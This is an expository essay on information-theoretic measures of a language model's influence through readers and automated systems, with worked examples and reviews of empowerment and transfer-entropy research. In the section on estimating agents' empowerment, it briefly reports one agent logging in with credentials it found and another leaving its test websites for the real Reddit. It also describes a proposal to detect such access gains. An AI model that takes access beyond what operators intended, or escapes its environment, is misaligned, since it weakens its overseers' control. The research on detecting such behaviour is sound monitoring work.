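# Measuring a language model's influence when it acts through readers and automated systems

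## What reach measures count, and how a deployed model acts on the world

A reach measure is any quantity meant to express the extent of an agent's influence, where the agent may be an animal, a robot, a company or a computer program. The simplest is a headcount, such as a newspaper's circulation or a broadcaster's audience, which stays the same whether or not anyone acts on what they read or watched. Other reach measures come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and count how many different effects an agent's actions can have on its surroundings. By that standard, a robot arm that can put a box in any of eight places has more influence over the box than an arm that can only leave it or knock it over.

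Large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce new text, fit neither kind of measure well. A language model mostly writes, and the effects of its writing depend on the person or program that reads it. A very large number of people read what a model writes, each in a separate conversation. The problem is easier to see after looking at cases that the mathematics does fit.

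### Bits and channels

Suppose a switch has four settings, which make a lamp in another room glow red, green, blue or white. Someone who sees the lamp without already knowing the setting starts with four equally likely possibilities and ends with one. Information theory measures this reduction in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two such answers identify one setting out of four, so the lamp conveys 2 bits.

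For the general case, write X for the setting and Y for the colour. The uncertainty about X before anyone looks is its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each setting. Looking at the lamp leaves some uncertainty H(X|Y). The difference is the mutual information between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

With reliable wiring, the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the wiring is faulty, so that the lamp shows the right colour nine times in ten and otherwise one of the other three at random, a watcher who sees green can't be sure it is the right colour. The remaining uncertainty is 0.63 bits, and the mutual information falls to 1.37 bits.

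Mutual information also depends on how people use the switch. If somebody leaves the reliable version on red 97% of the time and picks each other colour 1% of the time, the lamp conveys only 0.24 bits on average, since a watcher could nearly always have guessed. The wiring is as good as before. To describe the wiring itself, one takes the largest mutual information that any pattern of use can achieve, which is the channel capacity:

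C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The reliable switch has a capacity of 2 bits no matter who operates it. Using every setting equally often does not always convey the most information. If the blue and white bulbs give the same colour, using the four settings equally often conveys 1.5 bits, while showing each of the three distinguishable colours a third of the time conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

### Empowerment

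Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, used channel capacity to measure an agent's control. Designers of adaptive systems usually give a robot or simulated organism a utility function, which scores how good each situation is, and they have to invent a new one for each task. A similar problem seems to arise in nature, because death provides too little feedback for a small population to learn much about every situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single score that would apply to any creature and that the creature could work out from its own immediate circumstances.

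Their candidate came from looking at more specific scores. Sugar around a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all increase what their owner can do next. Players of the board game Othello had hit on something similar when they learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is crude, though, since two moves may have the same result and one move may have several. Channel capacity handles both complications. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through its environment, to its own later sensations:

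E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ ; S)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent's sensors register after the last action, and p(aⁿ) is the probability that the agent picks the sequence aⁿ. The result is in bits, and it is zero when the agent's actions don't affect what it later senses.

*Empowerment*, a later introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that without noise the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Their first example is a maze in which an agent can step north, south, east or west or stay put. Five moves allow 3,125 sequences, but on open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so five-step empowerment there is log₂ 61, or 5.9 bits. In a dead end the agent can only stay or step out, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

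Empowerment measures potential, as Salge and colleagues stress. The maximum in the formula is taken over everything the agent could do, so an agent that always does the same thing can still score highly. Empowerment also has a causal direction, whereas plain mutual information is symmetric. A barometer's needle and tomorrow's storm share information, but pushing the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. Empowerment uses the probabilities that hold when somebody sets the action from outside, so the channel from needle to storm has a capacity of zero.

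An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose somebody reverses the wiring of a lamp's two-way switch on a random half of mornings. An agent that can't see the wiring has 0 bits of control over the lamp, because "up" is as likely to turn it off as on, while an agent that can see the wiring has 1 bit. Knowledge of the situation never lowers empowerment and often raises it. This matters for language models because they have the earlier part of a conversation as input when they answer.

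The choice of endpoint matters most. Klyubin and colleagues defined what an agent does "solely in terms of what it perceives". If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon knows about it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, repeated the restriction and contrasted the agent's view with that of an all-knowing observer. The restriction made sense because the agent was supposed to use the score to guide its own behaviour. The mathematics does not require this restriction, since one can compute a capacity from actions to anything downstream of them. Researchers also use the word empowerment for the capacity from an agent's actions to the later state of its surroundings.

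### A deployed language model

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The company that owns the weights can run them on as many computers as it can pay for. One running copy in one conversation is an instance, and an instance usually has no access to what the others are reading or writing. All instances share a policy, the model's fixed tendency to respond to given inputs in given ways. A thousand instances given the same question in the same words will phrase their answers differently, because the software normally picks words partly at random, but all the answers come from the same distribution.

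There is often an operator between the model and the public: a business or developer that builds a product on the model, writes its standing instructions and decides what happens to its output. For example, an airline may use a model to run its help desk, and its customers may never learn whose model answered them.

Sometimes no person reads the output. Instead, a program extracts a category, a number or a command from it and acts on that. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a service for this purpose, the Decisions API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, the service has a model called Luna choose from a preset list of options within a fraction of a second. If the list has four options, the receiving program, like the person watching the lamp, gets at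 most 2 bits per call, however much computation went into the choice. The number of bits does not measure the stakes, since the same four-way choice could set the colour of a button or decide which patients a clinic calls back first.

ChatGPT gives an idea of the scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use it every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). At the previous year's conference, OpenAI (2025) claimed a little over 800 million. The newest figures, from a press briefing on 2 December, are still more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026).

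Operators' traffic is counted separately. In 2025 OpenAI said that 4 million developers had built on its models and that its API handled 6 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) a minute. A later company post, from when ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users, put API traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute but did not say how many people were behind it. The airline's customers contribute to the API's token count but are not included in ChatGPT's 1.2 billion.

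All of these numbers come from the company itself, and they describe products. OpenAI runs several models at once, so 1.2 billion is not the number of people using any one model. Users and operators are also getting harder to tell apart, since OpenAI's recap of the September event, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), includes an invitation for outside developers to offer their own products to ChatGPT's whole audience inside ChatGPT. Headcounts are still easy to obtain and understand, and some laws tie a company's duties to them.

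### Where the standard picture stops fitting

The agent in the maze senses its new position after each move, but in most conversations an instance of a language model gets little information about the effects of what it writes. For example, a user who asks which of two flats to rent may sign a lease the following week, and the instance will have no record of it unless the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it.

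Applied literally, the 2005 definition leaves out the lease, because the instance never senses it. It also gives an enormous score to an instance whose text nobody reads, because a language model takes its own words back in as input while it writes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol can write up to 128,000 tokens in one go (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). If we assume, for a round number, that each token is a free choice among 131,072 possibilities, or 17 bits, the noise-free formula gives such an instance about 2.2 million bits of empowerment.

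The remedy is to measure the capacity from the model's actions to the reader, or to the lease, rather than to what the model perceives. Someone assessing a model from outside wants the "god's eye view" that Klyubin and colleagues deliberately set aside. This capacity is easy to define but hard to compute. In a maze, the probabilities linking actions to outcomes follow from the floor plan. For a language model, they describe how people respond to text, and estimating them requires experiments on people.

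Some deployed models do observe results. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are agents that stay switched on, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Shivam reports that they keep working after the chat ends and can hand tasks to sub-agents. A dot that books a table can check whether the booking went through, which makes it much closer to the agent in the maze. Researchers have begun to estimate empowerment for language-model agents. People must still approve some important steps. According to Mediasat, the user confirms every payment that a dot makes through ChatGPT's wallet. As of December, dots also came only with paid plans, and roughly one weekly user in twelve pays. Models still usually produce text that somebody else has to act on.

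A deployed model acts in many places at once. Salge and colleagues note that any number of actuators can be combined into a single variable, so all of a model's replies this week could formally be treated as one action. The maximum would then be taken over every joint choice of replies, including perfectly coordinated ones, but instances that cannot see each other cannot make such a choice. A company that retrains the weights can shift all the replies together, though only in ways that a single policy allows.

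Measuring a deployed model's influence therefore requires working out what effect its output has through its readers. Mediated influence is influence that reaches the world only through another person's or system's response, and most of a language model's influence is of this kind. A two-thousand-word answer about mortgages may change one of the reader's beliefs or none, and a changed belief may never lead the reader to sign a mortgage.

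It is also unclear how to add up the influence of separate conversations. Klyubin and colleagues remark in their 2008 paper that Shannon information is not additive, and the lamp example shows why. A second lamp on the same switch lights another room but reveals nothing new about the setting, so the two lamps together still convey 2 bits. If ten thousand instances give ten thousand people the same advice, a count of bits and a count of people will differ as measures of how much has happened, and there is a case for each.

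A reply's influence may not all be due to the model. The reply depends on the operator's instructions and the user's question as well as the weights, and the user might have reached the same conclusion without the model. The model's effect is the difference from what would have happened otherwise, and that baseline can be hard to determine. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company has not explained how it made the comparison. Many of those users would presumably have typed the question into Google instead, so the model's effect on what they did next depends on what Google would have shown them.

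## One conversation as a channel from model to reader

Suppose a reader asks a language model whether to rent flat A or flat B. The reader chooses A with probability 0.55 if the model recommends A, and with probability 0.45 if it recommends B. The recommendation is the input of a noisy channel and the reader's decision is the output, so the capacity formula from the lamp example applies.

Write R for the recommendation and D for the decision. The mutual information is H(D) − H(D|R). Whichever flat the model recommends, the reader takes the other one 45% of the time, so the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation is always the entropy of a 45/55 choice:

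H(0.45) = −0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55 ≈ 0.9928 bits

H(D), the uncertainty about the decision beforehand, is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit if the model recommends each flat half the time. The capacity is therefore

C = 1 − H(0.45) ≈ 0.0072 bits

The reliable four-way lamp switch carries nearly 280 times as much information. Yet among 1,000 readers, recommending A rather than B would lead about 100 more to take A, a difference any landlord would notice. The capacity is so small because, near even odds, it grows with the square of the effect. It is roughly 2δ²/ln 2 bits, where δ is the distance of the probability from one half, here 0.05. Doubling the effect, to 0.60 against 0.40, quadruples the capacity to 0.029 bits. The capacity reaches a full bit only if the reader always follows the recommendation or always does the opposite.

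As with the lamp, the mutual information is lower when the model makes some recommendations more often than others. It drops to 0.0026 bits if the model recommends A to nine readers in ten, and to zero if the model recommends A to everyone.

The probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 are invented. Measuring real ones would require randomising the recommendations and observing what people do. Conversation transcripts are much easier to collect, and researchers have tried to estimate directed influence from such records.

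### Transfer entropy

Two records, like the barometer and the storm, can share information without either influencing the other, because they have a common history or respond to the same outside signal. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) gives the example of a simulated chain of sites, each influenced by its neighbour. At one setting, the sites alternate between two states in a fixed pattern, so neighbouring sites share 1 bit even though no information passes between them.

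Schreiber's solution was to compare two predictions. First, predict a process's next step from its own past. Then predict it again from its own past and the other process's past together. Transfer entropy is the average improvement:

T(Y→X) = Σ p(xₙ₊₁, xₙ, yₙ) log₂ [ p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ, yₙ) / p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ) ]

Here xₙ₊₁ is the next step of X, while xₙ and yₙ are the recent pasts of X and Y. The measure is zero for the alternating sites because each site's own past already determines what it does next. T(Y→X) and T(X→Y) can differ, so the measure is directional.

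Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over much of the range he examined. He added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger. The same problem arises in conversations, where two people may say related things because they are reading the same web page.

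### Semantic transfer entropy

To apply the formula to text, one needs the probability of a person's next message given what came before it. Language models provide such probabilities, since their training consists largely of predicting the next token. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, built a measure on this, semantic transfer entropy. For a source Y and a target X it is

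STE(Y→X) = E[ log₂ p(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(X | X⁻, Z⁻) ]

where X is the target's next message, X⁻ and Y⁻ are the earlier messages of target and source, and Z⁻ is what anyone else has said. E stands for the average over messages. In a two-person conversation Z⁻ is empty.

Goodall and colleagues first run the transcript through a language model, usually a small version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters, and record the probability of each token the target wrote. They then run the transcript again with the source's recent messages hidden when the model predicts the target's new message.

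The hiding uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a later one. An attention mask is a table of which tokens may draw on which others. Goodall and colleagues switch off only the entries that link the target's new message to the source's recent messages. This usually makes the target's words less probable. If the probability of "sure" is 1/4 with the source's request visible and 1/16 without it, that token contributes 2 bits. Adding up these contributions over the message and dividing by its length in tokens gives a figure in bits per token.

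Masking the source's messages is more complicated than deleting them, but it avoids shifting the position of all later text and changing how the model represents replies to those messages. However, the target's earlier replies stay visible, and the model processed them with the source's messages in view. Some of the source's content can therefore still reach the prediction through these replies, and the measure doesn't count this indirect influence.

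The measure also depends on how many turns back the hiding goes. For one set of dialogues, Goodall and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 25 turns and compared each with shuffled copies of the transcripts. They chose 16 turns because longer windows added little.

The first experiment used 3,000 artificial conversations written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to make each speaker mentally rigid or flexible. In mixed pairs, the flow from the flexible speaker to the rigid one averaged 0.51 bits per token, against 0.45 in the other direction. This gap is small compared with the variation between conversations. Since one model wrote both sides, the experiment shows only that the measure responds to a deliberate change in style.

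### Persuaders and therapists

The next test used 300 conversations in which one person (the persuader) tried to get another (the persuadee) to give money to charity. The flow from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, and the flow back averaged 0.05. The flow from the persuader was larger in 98% of the conversations. With the whole conversation visible, the two sides' messages were about equally hard to predict, so the persuadees were not simply more predictable speakers.

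Repeating the analysis with two other language models gave similar gaps, 1.70 against 0.11 and 2.61 against 0.12. The second model's figure was about 50% higher than Llama's on the same transcripts, so only comparisons within one model mean much.

Part of the gap may come from the method. When the target has said little, hiding the other speaker leaves the model almost nothing to predict from. The first replies to a persuader who opened the conversation would then score high almost regardless of what the persuader wrote. The flow from persuaders did fall between the opening and the middle of the conversations, which fits this explanation. However, Goodall and colleagues report that the gap persisted throughout.

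Annotators had marked which of ten persuasion strategies each persuader used, and several strategies were associated with lower flow. Conversations with a personal story scored about half a standard deviation lower than those without one, and the differences for appeals to credibility, small initial requests and practical information about donating were nearly as large. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such messages are self-contained, so a story about the persuader's childhood, for example, gives few clues to the persuadee's next sentence. The reported p-value for credibility appeals is below 0.001 in the main text but 0.032 in the supplement.

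Goodall and colleagues judged the donation amounts unsuitable for correlation with flow, because 61% of the outcomes showed no change. They instead tested whether flow predicted donating at all, and it didn't (p = 0.84). Of the 300 persuadees' conversations, 220 ended in a donation and only 80 did not, so this is weak evidence of no relationship. The estimate is compatible with one standard deviation of extra flow raising or lowering the odds of a donation by about a quarter.

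In the same analysis, each additional use of practical information about donating was associated with roughly 28% higher odds of a donation. This strategy was also among those associated with lower flow.

A set of counselling sessions gave a similar result. In motivational interviewing, the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. Goodall and colleagues measured 133 such sessions that practitioners had rated. Flow from therapist to client averaged 0.76 bits per token in the 110 good sessions and 1.62 in the 23 poor ones. The difference was also clear with one of the two other language models they used, and borderline with the other (p = 0.055). Clients also talked slightly less about changing in sessions with more flow from the therapist.

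Goodall and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A therapist who confronts a client or gives unwanted advice tends to provoke a predictable response, while one who asks open questions leaves the client free to respond in many ways. If that's right, a high score in therapy is partly a sign that the therapist is doing the job badly.

### Why flow and persuasion come apart

Semantic transfer entropy measures how much one person's words help to predict another person's next words. It is called "semantic" because a language model supplies the probabilities, but Goodall and colleagues are clear that the quantity is still Shannon's reduction of uncertainty. A reply can be easy to predict even if the reader hasn't changed their mind. If the model mentions that flat A has a garage, the reader may ask what parking costs, which produces high transfer entropy but tells us little about whether they will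 rent the flat. A reader who answers every recommendation with "thanks, I'll think about it" produces almost no transfer entropy, but may still take the recommended flat.

The two kinds of bits also differ in size. At 1.70 bits per token, a twenty-token reply adds up to 34 bits about wording, nearly five thousand times the 0.0072 bits about a decision in the flat example. That does not make the persuaders five thousand times as influential, because the two figures measure different things.

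Interpreting the flow figures causally requires further assumptions, which Goodall and colleagues take from Granger causality, the economist Clive Granger's test of whether one series helps to forecast another. One is that the relationship between the speakers stays the same throughout, but a conversation about charity moves from small talk to a request for money. Another is that nothing unobserved influences both speakers, but on an airline's help desk the customer and the model may both be working from the same refund policy. The language model that supplies the probabilities must also capture how each message depends on the earlier ones. Where these conditions are doubtful, Goodall and colleagues prefer the term "directed predictive coupling". *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) had already made the general point that transfer entropy, though directional, measures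 observed correlation.

Conditioning on the past causes another difficulty. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, consider two series of ones and zeros. X is a string of coin tosses. Each value of Y is 1 if the previous values of X and Y differed and 0 if they matched. Neither the past of X nor the past of Y alone helps predict the next Y, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit. James and colleagues argue that assigning this bit to X is a mistake because it comes from both series jointly. In their other example, a third series depends in the same way on two independent ones, and the transfer entropy from each of the two to the third is zero, although both influence it.

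Suppose half of a model's readers trust it and take the flat it recommends, while the other half distrust it and take the other flat. The recommendation determines every reader's decision. The transfer entropy from recommendation to decision is 1 bit if the readers' earlier messages reveal whether they trust the model, and zero if they don't.

This kind of difference exists even in the 0.0072-bit example. The probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 would arise if 10% of readers followed the model and the rest chose at random, or if 55% followed it and 45% did the opposite. The capacity is the same in both cases if the model can't distinguish the two kinds of reader, but if it can, the capacity averages 0.1 bits per reader in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

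### Estimating an agent's empowerment from its records

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, started from the agent's actions instead of from transcripts between people. They studied language models that work in steps: read a description of the situation, choose an action, read the result. Their measure, effective empowerment, is

𝓔 = E[ I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ) ]

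Here sₜ is the current state of the environment, aₜ is the agent's action, and s* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The average is over the states the agent visits.

Unlike the 2005 definition, this formula has no maximum over possible actions, so it describes how much the agent's actions vary under its own policy. In the flat example, a model that always recommends A would score zero.

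Song and colleagues could not estimate the formula from text by counting how often each state follows each action, because the same state can be worded in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Their program, EELMA, first turns each description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It then trains a network to score the description that really followed the current one above the others in a batch of possible later descriptions. The network learns to do this with and without information about the agent's action. The average gain in score from including the action is the estimate of the mutual information.

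The first tests used puzzles whose true values Song and colleagues could compute. In a five-by-five grid, an agent scored low when fixed boxes shut it in, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes. Across the grids and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the estimates ranked the states much as the true values did (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). Rewording the descriptions did little harm to the estimates in the grid, but in the Tower of Hanoi it cut the average estimate from 0.22 bits to 0.03, when the true value was about 0.30 bits.

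Stronger agents generally had more empowerment. In the grid, removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 and also lowered performance. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, empowerment tracked task performance on three of the four kinds of site, though Song and colleagues compared only four models. Pooling all the sites gave a much weaker rank correlation, 0.39. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are mainly evidence about the method.

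One test involved a shop's administration site that required a login. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found the credentials and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid credentials and slightly below zero when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains more access than its operators intended, without listing every kind of access in advance.

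Some high scores had little to do with ability. In about 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left for other sites, often the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than a better one because they invented invalid commands and got error messages that varied with what they had typed. In both cases the models' actions affected what came next without helping to complete the task.

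In all these tests the state is something like the position of the boxes or the contents of a web page. In principle it could include a reader's beliefs, but EELMA learns from records of descriptions, actions and later descriptions, and a belief appears in these records only if somebody writes it down. If a user reads a recommendation and changes her mind without saying so, the next description is the same as if she had not changed her mind. Song and colleagues say their measure does not capture "indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions, and actions", which is mediated influence.

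### When the reader speaks first

The reader's question usually comes before the model's recommendation and shapes it, which the examples so far leave out. Suppose the reader mentions a preference, equally often for A or B. Nine times in ten, the model recommends the flat the reader already prefers. The reader keeps that preference 95% of the time if the model agrees and 85% of the time if it disagrees.

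If a coin toss decided the recommendation, the reader from the beginning would take A with probability 0.55 after a recommendation of A and 0.45 after a recommendation of B, averaging over the two leanings. In the transcripts, however, the recommendation and decision match 87% of the time. That gives 0.44 bits, about sixty times the channel's capacity of 0.0072 bits. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the reader's own preference, which the model has repeated.

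Information theory can separate the two directions. Empowerment, in its 2005 form, applied to an agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) calls an open-loop system. In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy extended it to agents that react as they go by replacing mutual information with directed information. This measure adds up, over all steps, the information one sequence gives about the other's next step, given the other's past. James and colleagues point out that this sum is essentially a sum of transfer entropies, so their objections to transfer entropy also apply to directed information.

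Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalised the measure to any stretch of an interaction. They also use a conservation law: the total information that two sequences share equals the flow one way plus the flow the other way. With Q for the leaning that the reader mentions, the law gives

I(Q,D ; R) = I(Q;R) + I(R;D|Q)
0.540 ≈ 0.531 + 0.009 bits

The flow from reader to model is 0.531 bits, while the flow from model to reader is only 0.009 bits. The second figure slightly exceeds the capacity of 0.0072 bits because it takes the reader's leaning into account. A model that knew the leaning and chose its recommendations to convey as much as possible could reach 0.021 bits. Asking readers what they want before answering therefore increases the model's potential influence over them, even if the model uses the answers only to agree.

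Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions. Since two parties in a conversation observe each other's actions, the model's empowerment over the reader equals the reader's plasticity towards the model. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period have a combined upper limit, which depends on how many different signals the two sides can exchange. This limit hardly matters in ordinary conversation, because a page of text can carry thousands of bits and a choice between two flats takes up only one. It could matter for a program that accepts only a few preset answers from a model.

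The separation misses the influence of a perfectly predictable model. If the model always agreed with the reader's leaning, its recommendation would add no information beyond the leaning itself, so the flow from model to reader would be zero. Yet readers would keep their preference 95% of the time, compared with 85% if the model always disagreed. Maximising over all the policies the model might have had gives 0.021 bits again, but that figure describes a different model from the one the reader used.

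Abel and colleagues also sketch a version of plasticity that measures how observations affect an agent's internal state, such as its memory or beliefs, rather than its actions. Applied to a reader, it would detect a change of mind that the reader never mentions. They leave the idea for future work. Measuring it in human readers would mean asking them what they believe before and after reading the model's answer.

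## From the reader's belief to an act in the world

A reader who has come to prefer flat A still has to ring the landlord, persuade whoever is paying half the rent, and sign before somebody else does. The model's text may change a belief, the belief may lead to an act, and the act has an outcome, such as a lease. At every step, circumstances unrelated to the model also affect what happens next.

In the flat example, readers choose the recommended flat 55% of the time, which gives a capacity of 0.0072 bits. Suppose that 30% of readers then sign for the flat they did not choose, because their first choice has gone or a partner objects. The probability that a reader signs for the recommended flat is then 0.55 × 0.7 (choosing it and getting it) plus 0.45 × 0.3 (choosing the other and not getting it), or 0.52. The lease therefore differs from the recommendation 48% of the time, and the capacity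 from recommendation to lease is 1 − H(0.48), or about 0.0012 bits.

An error rate e that is the same for both flats multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 here. Near even odds, capacity grows with the square of that distance, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The number of people affected shrinks more slowly:

| Stage | Readers who end up with the recommended flat | Extra takers of A per 1,000 readers if the model recommends A instead of B | Capacity from the recommendation |
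|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 55% | 100 | 0.0072 bits |
| Lease | 52% | 40 | 0.0012 bits |
| One more step with 30% error | 50.8% | 16 | 0.0002 bits |

### The data processing inequality

The fall in the right-hand column is an instance of a theorem, the data processing inequality. Write R for the recommendation, D for the reader's decision and A for the act. If the act depends on the recommendation only through the decision, then

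I(R;A) ≤ I(R;D)

No later step can carry more information about the recommendation than the decision did. The proof takes a few lines. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which allows us to split the information that R shares with D and A together in two ways:

I(R; D,A) = I(R;D) + I(R;A|D)
I(R; D,A) = I(R;A) + I(R;D|A)

Once we know the decision, the act gives no further information about the recommendation, so I(R;A|D) = 0. Hence I(R;D) = I(R;A) + I(R;D|A). The last term can't be negative, so I(R;A) ≤ I(R;D). This holds whatever the frequencies of the model's recommendations, including those that achieve capacity, so capacity can't grow along the chain either.

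The same argument from the other end shows that I(R;A) is at most I(D;A). In the example, the decision and the lease share 0.119 bits, but only 0.0012 of those bits, about one hundredth, come from the recommendation. The rest come from whatever else influenced the reader's decision.

The condition fails if the reader's flatmate reads the same reply and rings the landlord himself. The recommendation can then affect the lease without going through her decision, so the lease may carry more information about the recommendation than her decision does. Treating both flatmates' decisions as one variable restores the condition, and the inequality holds again.

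The inequality limits only how many distinctions survive, so an act can carry fewer bits about the text than the belief that led to it and still have far larger consequences.

### Setting the recommendation from outside

The figure of 0.0012 bits assumes that the recommendation is unrelated to what the reader already wanted. In ordinary use, when readers mention a leaning and the model usually agrees with it, the recommendation and the choice match 87% of the time. With the 30% error added, the recommendation and the lease still match 65% of the time, which amounts to 0.064 bits, about 55 times the true capacity. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this overestimate, because it is a theorem about probabilities and holds whether or not one variable causes the next.

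In causal notation, p(D=A | R=A) is the probability that a reader chooses A given that we observe the model recommending it. p(D=A | do(R=A)) is the probability that the reader chooses A when somebody sets the recommendation to A regardless of the reader's leaning. In the example, the first probability is 0.87 and the second is 0.55.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, built a measure on this distinction. Their interventional information flow is mutual information with the observed probabilities of the effect replaced by the probabilities under intervention:

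I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

The denominator is the distribution of Y when somebody sets X at random, using each value as often as it normally occurs. The flow is 0.0072 bits from recommendation to choice and 0.0012 bits from recommendation to lease. These equal the capacities because the model in the example recommends each flat half the time. If it recommended one flat more often than the other, the flow would fall but the capacity would stay the same.

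Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, describe this as the difference between factual and potential influence, and they prefer the factual kind. Capacity can depend heavily on inputs that rarely or never occur, and the effects of such inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. For a deployed model, the factual measure describes the effect its recommendations have had, while capacity describes the effect different recommendations could have.

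Ay and Polani also define a conditional version, which measures the flow while other variables are held fixed. Holding the reader's leaning fixed can make this measure miss real influence.

### A model that adapts to its readers

In the earlier example, half of the readers trust the model and half do the opposite of what it recommends. If the model can tell the two groups apart and recommends A to readers who trust it and B to readers who don't, everybody takes A.

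The unconditional information flow from recommendation to choice is zero, because setting the recommendation to A for all readers would lead half to take A and half to take B, and setting it to B would give the same split. The flow with the reader's type held fixed is also zero, because a reader of a given type always gets the same recommendation. Yet the model has filled flat A. Janzing and colleagues use the same network as a counterexample, with abstract ones and zeros instead of readers. It has an input, a copy of that input, and an output that depends on whether the two match.

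Their alternative, causal strength, measures how much would change if somebody cut the link between recommendation and choice. The choice still needs some input, so it receives a recommendation drawn at random, with the model's overall frequencies but without regard to who the reader is. With Q for the reader's type, the causal strength of the link is

𝔠(R→D) = Σ p(q,r,d) log₂ [ p(d|q,r) / Σ p(d|q,r′) p(r′) ]

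This is a relative entropy, a standard measure in bits of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the two are the same. After the cut, a random recommendation would send half of each type to each flat. In fact everyone takes A, so every logarithm in the sum is log₂(1/0.5), and the causal strength is 1 bit.

The difference between the causal strength and the flow with type held fixed grows as the model gets better at recognising its readers. The causal strength is 1 bit however often the model mistakes a reader's type. The flow with type held fixed is 0.47 bits if the model is wrong one time in ten, and zero if it is never wrong.

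Causal strength also deals with the model that always agrees with the reader's leaning. If readers keep their leaning 95% of the time after agreement and 85% after disagreement, as before, the two measures depend on how often the model agrees:

| How often the model agrees with the reader's leaning | Information flow, leaning held fixed | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.021 bits | 0.021 bits |
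| Nine times in ten | 0.009 bits | 0.023 bits |
| Always | 0 bits | 0.024 bits |

The flow falls to zero as the model becomes more predictable, while causal strength rises slightly. Causal strength is the better measure for a model that adapts to its users.

Causal strength has its own blind spots, one of which comes from the comparison it makes. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that elderly people request more often, although it often fails for them. Cutting the link amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random. For a language model, the comparison is a world in which the same mixture of recommendations is shuffled among readers. A model that recommends A to everyone has a causal strength of zero, since shuffling identical recommendations changes nothing.

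Redundancy causes another problem. In one example from Janzing and colleagues, a receiver gets several copies of a message and goes by the majority. With three copies, cutting any single link has no effect, so each link has a causal strength of zero, but cutting all three destroys 1 bit. A reader who hears the same thing from a model, a search engine and a friend is in the same position. Janzing and colleagues do not claim that measures without the properties they ask for are wrong, and they say the right choice may depend on what one wants to know.

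### Readers with other sources

Readers often consult other sources before they act. A reader to whom a model recommends flat A may look up its reviews and choose it mostly because of them. The model has then influenced her choice both through its own words and by leading her to the reviews.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that separate the two routes. His example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between treated and untreated patients. The controlled direct effect is that difference when everyone takes the same prescribed amount of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the difference when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when nobody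 takes the drug, but each patient takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

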